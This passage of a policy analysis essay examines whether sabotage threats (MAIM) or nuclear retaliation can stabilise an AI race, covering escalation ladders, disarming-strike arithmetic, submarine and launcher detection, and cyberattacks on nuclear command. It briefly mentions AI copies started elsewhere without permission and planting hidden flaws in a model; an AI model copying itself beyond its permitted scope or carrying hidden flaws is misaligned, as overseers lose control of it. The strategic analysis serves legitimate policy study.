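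Progress can also be gradual overall but abrupt in one area. Pruet and colleagues describe "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary ability in a few narrow fields, such as cybersecurity. They also explain how a steady increase in computing power could produce a sudden jump in what a military can do. Some plans contain traps, which are moves that look good for several steps and turn out badly only later. Suppose that a trap in an opponent's supply arrangements becomes visible only eight decisions ahead. A planning system that looks seven decisions ahead will fall into it, while one that looks nine ahead can set it. This modest improvement gives one side a set of operations that the other can neither use nor avoid. A rival that judged the leader's progress by average performance might see nothing alarming until the leader already had this advantage.

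## The view that threats of sabotage can hold the balance

A rival that can sabotage the leading state's AI programme can threaten to do so. If the leading state believes the threat, it may never start a project that would provoke an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a national strategy around this idea. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could retaliate after a nuclear first strike.

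Hendrycks and his co-authors, like Katzke and Futerman, argue that a superintelligence under the leader's control would threaten the rival's survival, but they stress that a superintelligence under nobody's control would threaten it too. So even a rival that trusted the leader's intentions would have a reason to disable the project if it doubted that the leader's engineers could control the system.

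"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes threats of sabotage mainly to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. The paper describes a hypothetical AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

The threat rises in steps. The first is espionage, and the second is covert sabotage, which degrades a project without revealing who did it. Then come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, missile strikes on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. They want states to agree on what the steps mean, so that a government hit by a low one takes it as a warning rather than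 the start of a war.

They also claim that MAIM already describes the world, since nobody can defend a large data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. They want states to preserve this vulnerability deliberately, as the superpowers did when they limited their missile defences under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. States would also put data centres far from cities, accept inspections, and perhaps build joint off-switches. They intend the standoff to buy time for better verification, not to last for decades.

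Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy, along with non-proliferation and competitiveness. Terrorists have less to lose than governments and so are harder to deter. Non-proliferation therefore aims to keep advanced chips and model weights away from them, through measures such as export licences and chips that report which country they are in. This also helps deterrence, because a government that knows where the chips are knows where a recursion could run. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and making chips at home in case a crisis over Taiwan cuts off the supply.

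The three parts partly conflict. Security that stops terrorists from stealing model weights also keeps out the rival's spies, and MAIM depends on those spies. Delaney suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, that people who want MAIM to work should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI companies. Competitiveness has a similar problem because chips a country buys for its economy can later run a recursion.

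For the threat to deter, the rival must see the project in time and be able to stop it. The leader must believe that the rival would act, and that it would hold back if the leader complied. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, which largely overlap with these. Abecassis agrees that states will act if a rival races to superintelligence, but he thinks MAIM as proposed is unlikely to produce a stable balance.

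### Seeing the project in time

A recursion is more like a trend than a single event such as a nuclear attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem, because the leader can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that fully automated research is about as late as a red line can be drawn. The same agents might be writing ordinary software one month and designing their successors the next. He also finds the plan for inspections circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make the leader admit inspectors, but without inspectors the rival may not know when to carry out the threat.

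Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce a superintelligence, which is long enough to notice and disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no one has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. The example supports them only in part, because everybody would know the day the grid went down, but people might stop directing the research without anyone knowing which day it happened.

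According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development since August and played some part in more than 90 per cent. The company had over 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once. A foreign government threatening sabotage would have to decide whether to act at 26, 60 or 95 per cent, and it would know the figure only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

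A numerical red line might help. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Lower loss generally means a better model. The companies would not cross a limit until they could monitor their AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He shares the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight, which is close to the line that Hendrycks and his co-authors want to draw. But he sees drawbacks in using loss as the measure. Going by his figures, some of which appear in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3. GPT-4.5 had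 a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of general capability, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149.

Poor visibility can also lead a rival to attack a harmless project, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that ignorance would frighten a rival under any doctrine. But a government that has planned, rehearsed and publicly threatened sabotage is probably more likely to act on a mistaken report than one that hasn't.

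### Stopping it

Deterrence by denial persuades an opponent that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades it that success won't be worth the harm that follows. The lower steps of MAIM rely mostly on denial, and Abecassis doubts that they can obstruct a project enough. Developers who discover damage to a model can restore an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects. This slows progress on both sides, but he has yet to see a game in which sabotage, or even missile strikes, stopped it.

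Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. A leader loses its project whether it gives the project up to avoid sabotage or suffers the sabotage, so it may as well go ahead and hope to keep it.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let G be what the leader would gain from a decisive advantage, K what it still has to spend on the project, and s, as before, the chance that sabotage stops it. If giving up is worth nothing to the leader, it goes ahead whenever

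(1 − s)G > K.

With G at 100 and K at 5, sabotage has to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time to deter. If the rival also threatens wider harm to the leader, valued at 30, the required success rate falls to 65 per cent. If instead the leader expects to gain 20 from stopping, because the rival would stop too, the rate falls to 75 per cent. With both, it is 45 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, but they support Abecassis's conclusion that sabotage which only delays a project can't deter by itself and would push states towards punishment, which is more dangerous. They also suggest that a rival can rely much less on threats if it makes a good offer.

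Hendrycks and Khoja argue first that sabotage would work better than the critics think, because today's AI projects are exposed. The hardware is too large and too hot to hide, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. The leader could fix these weaknesses, but only by taking time and money from its research. They also argue that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence altogether. If a leader spends heavily on hardening its data centres, refuses inspections and ignores minor sabotage, it has at least revealed its intentions. This second argument concedes a lot, though, because a threat that exposes the leader as an aggressor without stopping it gives the rival warning that the balance is about to end but doesn't preserve it.

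### Being believed

A state can also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, under which the United States might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might reasonably prefer some risk of American domination to some risk of nuclear war, and an American president who believed this would ignore their threats of sabotage. Most people also currently regard training an AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage.

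Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic facts, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely prepare this kind of operation. Rehman and colleagues complain that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is self-defence against a coercive bid for total dominance. They add that MAIM is a threat to pre-empt, like the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and that critics misread it as a threat to retaliate. A saboteur who pre-empts doesn't need to survive a first strike, and the prospect of sabotage can deter even if nobody could prove who was responsible.

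The point about retaliation is fair, and it answers several of the differences from nuclear deterrence that Wildeford and Delaney list. The Iranian example is less helpful because attacking Iran's programme did not risk a nuclear reply. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but the leader in an AI race probably would.

Threats at the bottom of the escalation ladder are the most credible but do the least damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that major AI projects could become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, which seems plausible once governments take an interest in their security. The threat would then depend on missiles alone, which they call dangerously unstable. A rival that noticed a recursion would have almost no options between spying and war.

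Delaney is one of the few people to put numbers on this argument. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he puts the chance that it will delay the American programme by at least six months through sabotage at 60 per cent. If that happens, he sees a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 per cent, so someone can find each step of the argument more likely than not and still expect MAIM to fail. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and Delaney notes that the premises affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

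### Holding back if the leader complies

A threat of sabotage works only if the leading state believes that stopping will spare it the attack, because otherwise it has no reason to stop. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise this when they ask states to distinguish a destabilising project from a data centre used to answer customers' questions, and they hope that inspections will help states do so.

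The promise is difficult to keep because covert sabotage is tempting even when the leader is not racing. It takes few resources, is easy to deny, and narrows the leader's advantage in fields from medicine to weapons. In the war games that Abecassis describes, both sides routinely sabotage each other, as they do in the simplest of Root's models. If that became normal, a leader would suffer roughly the same sabotage whether it raced or not.

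Hendrycks and colleagues mention that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, and count this as an advantage because it helps conceal sabotage. But it also makes a rival's promise to stop sabotage hard to verify. Suppose the leader agrees to keep people in charge of its research in return for that promise, and two months later a large training run fails. The leader can't tell whether a bug or the rival caused the failure, so it can't tell whether the rival has kept its word, and a rival that had stopped would have trouble proving it.

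The rival also has to restrain its own programme. Delaney argues that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead at home, the United States would very likely escalate, but that if China were frightened enough to commit sabotage, it would probably also accept limits on itself. Fear of losing control of the AI would support such a bargain better than fear of America, because a state that fears only American dominance would be glad to build the superintelligence itself.

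### Copies, hidden sites and lost time

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, assumes an AI project with a large, visible site. An AI workforce that can copy itself is less tied to any one place, because the leading state can store the model weights in twenty locations. Destroying one building would then destroy none of the agents' skill, whereas a bomb that killed the Manhattan Project's physicists would have destroyed knowledge that took decades to acquire.

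Running copies are much easier to destroy, because each one needs chips and power. If the leader has a million agents spread evenly over ten sites, an attack on one site leaves 900,000 and an attack on nine leaves 100,000. The remaining agents are as capable as before, and the leader can assign them to whatever matters most. The attack would set the leader back, but how quickly it recovers depends on how quickly it can get more chips and electricity, since it doesn't have to train replacements. Sabotage might be even less effective against copies that an AI had started elsewhere without permission, which is a problem for a strategy that is also meant to prevent loss of control.

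The ability to copy AI models also helps the rival. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that stealing model weights is a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft is probably the least violent form, but a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of the stolen model.

Dispersal protects data centres much as concealment protects missiles, but it may have the opposite effect on stability. Hidden missiles preserve a state's ability to retaliate, which threatens nobody who doesn't attack first, whereas hidden data centres protect the very project that a rival fears. Under MAIM, the rival would see construction at many small or buried sites as preparation for a bid for dominance, and it would be tempted to act before the work was finished. The construction would look the same if the leader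 only wanted its hospitals and banks to survive a cyberattack. The resilience that Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller recommend could therefore alarm a rival that relied on MAIM.

Dispersal takes time, and Delaney notes that computing power is still very centralised. He also thinks a rival might get a similar result by planting hidden flaws in a model, or merely claiming to have done so, because the leading state might then hesitate to use its own AI for military work.

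The faster a recursion runs, the less time the rival has to sabotage it. If a recursion needs a year to produce a decisive lead, and the rival takes four months to notice it and agree on a response, eight months are left. The rival would be too late if the recursion needed only three months. Progress has already sped up a good deal. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR cautioned that this might apply only to well-specified tasks.

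Speed also reduces the value of a delay. Suppose the leader is ahead by a year of the rival's progress, and sabotage halts the leader's work for six months. If both normally move at the same pace, the gap is halved and stays halved. If the leader normally moves twice as fast, it restores the whole gap within six months of restarting. The rival would have to attack repeatedly, against defences that had improved each time.

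Agents that can reconfigure themselves would help with those defences. They could move work away from a damaged site, repair the flaw that let the attacker in, and search for similar flaws around the clock. A method of sabotage might therefore work only once. This would undermine MAIM's ladder, which relies on small attacks as warnings. If the leader learns from each small attack how to stop the next, the rival has a reason to skip the warnings and use everything it has at once. It isn't known how well AI agents would defend a data centre against a determined state, since the rival may also have capable agents. If only the leader has them, it would presumably have the advantage.

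### Algorithms and chips

How much sabotage can achieve depends partly on what drives AI progress. Hendrycks and colleagues treat chips as the equivalent of enriched uranium, and cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between a model's performance and the computing power used to train it. A state can find and destroy chips, but it can't destroy ideas for training models more efficiently or every copy of a model's weights.

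Kaplan's statement of December 2026 therefore matters for strategy. He wrote that recent gains in what models can do had come mainly from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He also wrote that compute was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Together, these claims mean that training a strong model takes less computing power than outsiders had assumed, but discovering how to train the next one takes a great deal.

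A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy roughly 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, it would cost about $140 million. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A run of this size is a small part of that total, and the leader could repeat it or move it to another site, so sabotaging a single run would achieve little.

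The small size of these runs is also a problem for proposals to police AI by watching large clusters, including Abecassis's suggestion that concentrations of computing power serve as an earlier red line. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. A reply notes that Kaplan spoke of most Claude models, so the strongest ones may well have used more.

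An attack on the leader's total supply of chips could slow its research more if AI agents do that research, because automation makes the leader more dependent on hardware that can be destroyed. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute raised to the power 0.45. With human researchers, losing half the compute would leave progress at about 73 per cent of its former rate, because the labour would be unaffected. With AI agents, the labour also runs on chips, so losing half of them would halve both inputs and reduce progress to 50 per cent. Losing nine-tenths would leave 35 per cent with human researchers and 10 per cent with agents. The exponents are assumptions, but automation should increase the leader's dependence on hardware in most models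 of this kind.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives another reason why chips still matter. Many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at one scale and four times as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger. A leader that lost its big clusters would still know these techniques but would benefit less from them.

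Sabotage can still slow an automated research programme considerably if it reaches a large share of the leader's chips. This would mean attacking many data centres at once, a step near the top of the escalation ladder, where the threat is hardest to believe. The leader could also reduce the slowdown by moving chips from its customers to its research agents. To prevent this, a rival would also have to attack the data centres that serve the public, which it had promised to spare.

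## The view that nuclear retaliation limits what any lead can buy

James Fearon thinks a rival that can't stop the leader's AI programme can still protect itself with its nuclear missiles. In his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state take much territory from a nuclear-armed opponent or coerce it over anything vital. He applies this to everything from current models to superintelligence. If he is right, a state can survive coming second in the race, and states have much less reason to race or to attack data centres.

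### Punishment without victory

Fearon, following Schelling, attributes the political effect of nuclear weapons more to how a state can use them than to the size of the explosions. With nuclear weapons, a state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to win the war first, so a country's survival depended on the size of its forces, and ultimately on its population, wealth and allies.

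Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, about 7 per cent of the United States', and a tiny economy compared with either. Such a country would once have needed a powerful ally to survive, but Fearon thinks its nuclear weapons now protect it without one. The United States' advantage in warheads, tanks and money also hasn't noticeably helped it get the Kim government to stop building weapons. An AI boom would only widen this advantage, which is already vast.

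North Korea is a weaker example than it looks, because nobody invaded it between the armistice of 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006. It had a treaty with China, and Fearon himself notes that it could hit Seoul with conventional missiles. Russia is a better example. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed their *Foreign Affairs* essay on AI and nuclear deterrence with the podcast 80,000 Hours in November 2025. In the interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026), Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. But the United States still can't push Russia very far on issues over which Russia would risk nuclear war.

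Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. The side willing to run the greater risk wins, and that is often the side with more at stake.

A simple version of the auction shows what an AI lead would have to change. Let B be what a state gains if it stands firm and the other side backs down, D what it loses in a nuclear war, and r the risk of war. Standing firm is worthwhile if (1 − r)B is greater than rD, which means that the highest risk the state will accept is

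B / (B + D).

Suppose the leader wants a piece of the rival's territory. The land is worth 50 to the rival and 10 to the leader, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. The rival will accept up to a 33 per cent risk of war and the leader only 9 per cent, so the leader backs down first, whatever the size of their armies.

AI matters here if it reduces the leader's D. The leader would accept more risk than the rival once its expected loss in a nuclear war fell below 20. If it expected to lose only 10, it would accept a risk of 50 per cent. So the leader could gain a good deal of coercive power without being able to fully disarm the rival, which makes Fearon's conclusion more sensitive to partial success than he suggests.

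The threat of retaliation also protects only what a state would plausibly fight a nuclear war over. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A state with AGI might win proxy wars all over the world without threatening a nuclear power's territory. They conclude that if deterrence holds, a United States that lost the AGI race would lose its power to police the globe but could still defend itself.

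### Three ways to escape retaliation

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways AI might prevent nuclear retaliation. The leading state could find and destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, disable the command networks that would order a reply, or intercept the missiles in flight. Hendrycks and colleagues take these possibilities seriously, and imagine a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can't hide, AI that pinpoints mobile launchers, and a missile shield that leaves the other side unable to strike back.

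Fearon objects to arguments that assume AI can do anything the laws of physics allow. If someone suggests that AI could hack a nuclear command system, he can answer that the rival will disconnect the system. He has no answer if they then suggest that AI could brainwash the officers who run it, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among anyone's five worst problems in that world. Racing for a lead in AI wouldn't make sense there, because nobody could safely trust their own government with those powers.

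This is fair, but it doesn't settle what a less than godlike AI could do. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case against Fearon's view, without assuming new physics. It lists six things an attacker has to do at once: prevent the victim from launching on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Doing all six together has been too expensive, but AI might make it cheap by the mid-2030s.

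### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose the rival has 100 nuclear targets, and the leader has a 0.99 probability of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The chance that exactly one survives is also about 37 per cent, and the chance that two or more survive is about 26 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident of destroying everything, the leader would need a probability of about 0.9995 per target, or about one failure in 2,000.

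The leader could fire several weapons at each target. If one warhead destroys a silo 90 per cent of the time, two will do so 99 per cent of the time and four 99.99 per cent. But this works only if the misses have unrelated causes. If the leader is wrong about where a launcher is, firing more warheads at the same spot won't help.

Failures with a common cause can make it more likely that an attack destroys every target, but also leave more survivors when it fails. Suppose a software fault ruins the whole attack 1 per cent of the time and everything works otherwise. Each target still has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, but the chance of destroying all 100 is now also 99 per cent. The average number of survivors is still one, but the leader usually faces none and occasionally faces all 100. For a given average reliability, assuming that failures are independent may therefore make a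 disarming strike look harder than it is.

A single error that affects every strike also limits the chance of success. Suppose the leader has a 0.9995 chance of destroying each target, but there is a separate 10 per cent chance that decoys have fooled its sensors and misled it about all the targets. The chance of complete success falls from 95 to about 86 per cent, and no improvement to individual weapons can raise it above 90 per cent. An AI workforce made of copies may be especially prone to such errors, because copies of one model share its blind spots and may all accept the same false picture.

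The leader would also have trouble knowing whether that 10 per cent was accurate. Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani all stress that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real opponent. This argument is strong for the attack as a whole, but weaker for its parts. A navy could follow submarines for a year and check its predictions against later sightings, but it couldn't test whether thousands of steps would work in the same few minutes against people trying to stay alive.

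Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a government would need complete certainty of a clean strike, since even 5 per cent of China's or Russia's arsenal could cause immense damage. Under the formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a less certain government could still gain from attacking if the prize were large enough. If retaliation would mean a loss of 100 and the attack itself a loss of 1, a leading state with a 37 per cent chance of a clean strike needs a prize worth about 175 to justify attacking. With a 95 per cent chance, it needs a prize worth only about 6. A president who believed the chance was 95 per cent would have much less reason to hold back, so a lot depends on whether any president would be that confident.

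Winter-Levy doubts that a state with a decisive lead would use it for conquest, and notes that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer anybody. But that restraint was not inevitable. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

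### Submarines

The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks the radar waves used to find aircraft, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, the sea distorts it, and commercial shipping adds more noise every year. According to Winter-Levy, modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide because neither has detected the other. He adds that each may carry as many as 200 warheads, so failing to find even one submarine could make victory meaningless.

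AI could help a state find enemy submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, steering underwater drones, or breaking into the systems that navies use to communicate with their submarines. Pimpale adds satellites, whose radar can under some conditions detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Lasers of certain frequencies can also reach a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. But these methods detect a submarine only briefly. Pimpale concedes that only underwater drones could follow one consistently, and they are not yet good enough at operating on their own.

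Pruet and colleagues give an undersea example in which ten years of AI-assisted research yield a century's worth of progress. The example is a good reason not to assume that today's limits will last, but it is less helpful for judging whether the extra progress would make submarines detectable. Research can't extract a signal that isn't there, and some of the same research could make submarines quieter. Still, a state hunting submarines needs only one method that works, and it may be one that nobody has thought of.

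Redesigning submarines to defeat a new detection method would be slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first Columbia-class boat formally began in 2020 and is not expected to finish until 2031.

Navies have quicker countermeasures. They can jam sensors, attack them, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Some Chinese experts consider the American undersea surveillance network vulnerable, according to Military Times, and an article Singer lists in *China's Technology and Military* reports that China is building its own network. Fearon passes on a suggestion that worried governments could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no foreign submarine could hunt them, though a lake would be a much smaller area to search from space.

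### Mobile launchers, decoys and dice

Mobile launchers are easier targets. They are large land vehicles visible to satellites, and AI is good at the kind of pattern recognition needed to find them. Winter-Levy observes that the United States probably already collects more images than its analysts can examine. Governments also supply training data when they parade their launchers in public. Defense-Aerospace's *China's New Missiles, Drones and Carrier Aircraft Test U.S. Intelligence Capacity* (2025) lists the road-mobile DF-61 and an updated DF-31 among the missiles that China drove past Tiananmen Square in 2025.

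Many of the defences are cheap. Crews can move at night or under cloud, park in tunnels, and hang netting over roads. Decoys give the leader many more vehicles to watch and perhaps attack. With four convincing decoys for each of 100 launchers, the leader has to destroy 500 objects instead of 100. If it has a 0.99 chance of destroying each object, it still has a 37 per cent chance of destroying every real launcher, but it needs five times as many weapons. Decoys reduce the leader's confidence more if it doesn't know how many objects there are.

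Fearon also suggests randomisation. If a commander rolls dice to choose a launcher's next hiding place, an AI can't predict it from earlier choices. A satellite could still watch the launcher drive there, so randomisation works best where the hunter's coverage has gaps. A state could create gaps during a crisis by attacking satellites, though Lalwani recognises that this would be very provocative.

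### Whether the sensor problem has a solution

Military leaders have predicted the end of concealment before, yet militaries can still hide their launchers. In 1996 General Ronald Fogelman, then head of the US Air Force, said that in the first quarter of the 21st century, which has now passed, it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the surface of the earth.

Edward Geist of RAND draws on theoretical computer science in *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023) to argue that such predictions fail for a reason faster computers won't remove. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's (2025) review of the book, explains that some data are false because sensors fail and enemies plant lies. An analyst therefore needs a theory of which reports to distrust, and more reports of the same doubtful quality can't supply one.

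The other part concerns computational complexity, or how quickly the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Many arrangements of launchers and decoys could produce the same sensor readings. More sensors rule out some of these arrangements but also make the calculation harder, and Geist argues that the demand for computing power grows faster than anyone can supply it.

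The difficulty appears in a common tracking problem, in which three sensors each report ten objects and a computer must work out which reports refer to the same object. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the first sensor's reports with the second's and the same number of ways to add the third's, for a total of about 13 trillion combinations. A fourth sensor raises the total to about 50 billion billion. Fast methods can find the best match for two sensors without trying every combination, but no known method is fast in every case for three or more.

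Lin admires the book but sees two limits to this argument. The problem is intractable in the worst case, but ordinary cases may be much easier. If the ten objects are far apart and the sensors are sharp, a laptop can match them. An approximate answer may also be good enough and take far less computing.

So it is too strong to call every possible hunt for missiles "computationally intractable". The hard cases still help the defender, who can use decoys and jamming to push the hunter towards them. Lin points out that defenders generally know their own forces better than the attacker does and can test their countermeasures against simulated attacks. Geist therefore expects AI to be most useful to the side that is hiding. Rendall and colleagues also mention that AGI might make nuclear weapons more survivable in some respects. But it is unclear whether a rival with weaker AI than the leader's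 could keep up the deception.

### Disabling the order to fire

Cyberattack may be the most plausible of the three routes, because a rival's missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear command networks probably have flaws that an AI could find. Even a temporary disruption might delay retaliation long enough for the leader to destroy the rival's launchers and submarines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that fast autonomous weapons, such as swarms of small drones, might knock out command posts directly.

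The standard defence against hackers is an air gap, meaning the system has no connection to outside networks. Nuclear systems already have air gaps to a considerable extent, and Fearon recommends more rigorous ones. For messages that must travel by radio, he suggests strong encryption and random code tables printed on paper. Air gaps can be crossed, as when Stuxnet reached Iranian machines with no internet connection, probably on removable drives. But crossing one usually requires a person or a physical object in the right place, and running more copies of an AI doesn't provide that.

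Some states have prepared to retaliate even if their leaders die or lose contact with their forces. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister, and the Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system known as Dead Hand. According to a report cited in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), orders in China would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, and lower command posts may be deep underground, on the road or in the air.

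An attacker can't try out its malware on a live nuclear network without risking the war it wants to avoid, because a rival that discovered the intrusion might fear that an attack was about to begin. The attacker could test the malware on a copy of the network, but it wouldn't know whether the copy was accurate. It therefore has little reason to trust a cyberattack to make a first strike succeed, but attempting the cyberattack could still start a war.

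Goldstein and Salib describe how a frightened government might respond. It could let officers lower in the chain of command launch missiles, so that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. It could also build a system that fires automatically unless someone regularly sends a coded message to stop it. Either measure would make an AI-assisted decapitation much less useful, but it would also make an accidental or rogue launch considerably more likely.

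### Intercepting what is left

Intercepting a missile has always cost more than adding one. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would have the advantage. The leading state might then put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit. The United States considered such a scheme, called Brilliant Pebbles, in the 1980s but dropped it because of its cost.

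Pimpale's figures don't support so large a change. The example needs a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale predicts a fall of about tenfold, which would only make an interceptor cost as much as a missile. Even tenfold looks optimistic. At the two American rocket companies that Pimpale examines, research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. The rest includes welding, assembly, materials and some engineering. Pimpale argues that many components are also expensive mainly because of the research and testing behind them. This may be right, but for costs to fall tenfold, it would have to apply to most of the remaining spending.

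Fearon thinks near-perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, decoys can overwhelm sensors, and crews can program a missile before launch so that there is no signal to intercept afterwards. States could also avoid missiles altogether by smuggling small nuclear devices into the other country, releasing underwater drones near its ports, or using weapons like Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo. Goldstein and Salib mention a still more desperate threat, in which a state would set off a hidden stockpile on its own soil, leaving nothing to intercept, and harm everyone through nuclear winter.

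These options make a perfect shield very unlikely, but Fearon treats missile defence and the disarming strike as separate problems, and the leading state could combine them. Suppose that each of the 100 targets in the example is a missile with one warhead, that a first strike destroys each with a probability of 0.99, and that a shield stops nine in ten of the survivors. Each warhead then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. The probability that none gets through is about 90 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the strike alone.

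The combination is less effective against submarines. If one boat with 12 missiles survives, a shield with a 90 per cent chance of stopping each missile has only a 28 per cent chance of stopping all 12. A leading state that trusted both systems would still have to worry about a nuclear bomb smuggled in a shipping container. But smuggled bombs are a poor basis for stability, because a government that found one in its capital would probably take it as the start of an attack.

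### Which side adapts faster

Most of the countermeasures work only if the rival has time to adopt them. Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI progress becomes a military advantage with how quickly threatened states respond. If the advantage comes faster, a normally safe arsenal will be vulnerable for periods. He warns that the rival might not notice, because a state can get better at analyzing existing satellite images without any construction that spies could find.

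The leader also needs time to build and launch the satellites, interceptors and underwater drones that Pimpale's plan depends on. Fearon argues that even a brilliant weapon design requires manufacturing, training and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. A rival can hang nets over roads or keep more bombers in the air long before the leader finishes a satellite constellation. But AI-assisted hacking and image analysis are software, so if they improved greatly within a month, the leader could use them almost at once. A sudden period of vulnerability is most likely in these areas.

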